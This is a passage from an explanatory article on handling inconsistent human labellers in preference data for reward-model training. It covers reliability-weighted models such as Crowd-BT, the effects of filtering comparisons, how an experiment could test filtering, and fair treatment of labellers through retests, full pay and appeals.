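Other methods estimate each labeller's reliability and the scores of the answers at the same time, without repeats. An early example is Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that answer A beats B, a labeller with reliability β picks A with probability

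βp + (1 − β)(1 − p)

A labeller with β = 1 follows the scores, and one with β = 1/2 picks at random. This is the commitment model in different notation. Substituting η = 2β − 1 gives ηp + (1 − η)/2, which is how Liu and colleagues describe a labeller who is careful with probability η. Crowd-BT needs test questions to get its first estimates of β.

Shejole and colleagues' own method doesn't need test questions. It uses a different formula, in which d is the difference between the two answers' scores:

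P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

A labeller with β = 1 follows the scores, one with β = 0 picks at random, and one with β = −1 does the opposite of what the scores predict. People whose choices look nearly random get little influence, and more precise people get more, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains for similar models. Shejole and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones and remained accurate with many spammers.

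But both formulas use the same scores for every labeller, so a labeller with unusual tastes looks unreliable. If her tastes are the reverse of the majority's, her β is negative and the method counts her vote for a warm answer as evidence against it, which is worse for her than being left out. Mistaking unusual tastes for unreliability is also the main weakness of checks based on agreement between people, but weights based on repeats avoid it.

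### Dropping comparisons instead of people

A company can also keep all its labellers and drop only the comparisons on which they contradict themselves. This would remove the comparison between the two polite replies to "Hello" without removing the labellers who judged it.

Removing inconsistent answers also makes weak preferences look strong. If labellers each pick A over B four times out of five, and the company asks twice and keeps only the pairs of answers that match, A gets 94% of the remaining labels instead of 80%. This filtering squares the ratio of the two probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of that ratio, so it doubles whatever the original probability was.

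The company would also have to ask every question twice, since 50 repeats don't measure consistency on the other 950 comparisons. In practice, researchers often drop comparisons on which labellers disagree with each other. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because labellers couldn't reach a consensus. This also removes questions on which each labeller has a firm view but those views differ.

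### Do the trained models get better?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared reward models trained with and without the labellers who failed repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect on reward models an open question. Cai and Li's simulation found a benefit from keeping the most attentive 80% of users, but its attentive users all had the same preferences, so filtering couldn't remove a minority preference.

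Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with human labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimated each labeller's reliability from agreement with other people, used it to infer the preferred answer in each comparison, and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agreed. They trained two language models on two datasets, each with three methods that don't need a separate reward model. The results were better than with ordinary training in 32 of 36 cases, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant.

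It's hard to tell how much of this came from identifying unreliable people. The HelpSteer2 dataset has no labeller identifiers, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. On the other dataset, MultiPref, their method also classified 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12%, and dropped them all.

One test compared the full method with simpler versions, using Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimisation on MultiPref. The full method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons on which labellers had reported the least confidence raised it to 45.2%, about half as much. Weighting comparisons by agreement without estimating reliability lowered it to 42.5%.

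An experiment on removing inconsistent labellers would need at least three training sets: all the labels, only the labels from people who passed the repeated questions, and a random sample of all the labels that is the same size as the second set. It should test each resulting model on new labels from both people who passed and people who failed. If the test included only people who passed, the model trained on their labels could do better just because its training data left out everyone else's preferences.

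### Before anyone loses work

Sometimes the company should change its instructions instead of removing labellers. Liu and colleagues mention updated guidelines and retraining as alternatives to filtering. In pilot rounds for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the share of correctness judgements on which all three labellers agreed rose from 61% to 75% after researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions. This figure measures agreement between labellers, but clearer instructions could plausibly make each labeller more self-consistent too.

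*Cheems* (2025) had labellers discuss their disagreements and settle them by the guidelines rather than by personal judgement, and sent unresolved cases to other teams. This works well for finding factual errors, but it removes the labellers' personal preferences, which is a problem if the company wants to collect them.

A labeller who fails a check should get a second batch of repeated questions before she loses any pay. This batch should contain clear-cut comparisons, because a careful labeller who wavers on close calls would probably fail them again.

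When a company removes inconsistent labellers, a labeller's income may depend on which comparisons she gets. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller. Suppose the company uses 20 and requires matching answers on at least 17. A careful labeller who gets easy comparisons and matches 98% of the time fails less than once in a thousand tests. If she gets controversial ones and matches 80% of the time, as people did in the kidney experiment, she fails 59% of the time.

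In PluriHarms, too, inconsistency depended more on the topic than on the person. In the statistical model that Ghafouri and colleagues used to test personal traits, differences between topics accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between people for only about 11%. A company should therefore at least compare labellers who worked on similar topics.

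New labellers are at particular risk of being removed. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons, which made their scores unstable. A company that closed the lowest-scoring accounts would mostly be dismissing people whose reliability it had little data on.

The company can give someone's labels less weight in training and still pay her in full for them, so that a wrong estimate harms her much less.

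Rights of appeal for preference labellers are poorly documented. Ghafouri and colleagues' checklist calls for a qualitative review before anyone is excluded, but it doesn't include asking the labeller for her explanation. A company could show her the comparisons on which she contradicted herself, with both of her choices, and ask why they differ. It couldn't use those comparisons as hidden repeats again, and she might make up a reason. But if she says she missed a wrong date the first time, the reviewer can check the date in the answer.
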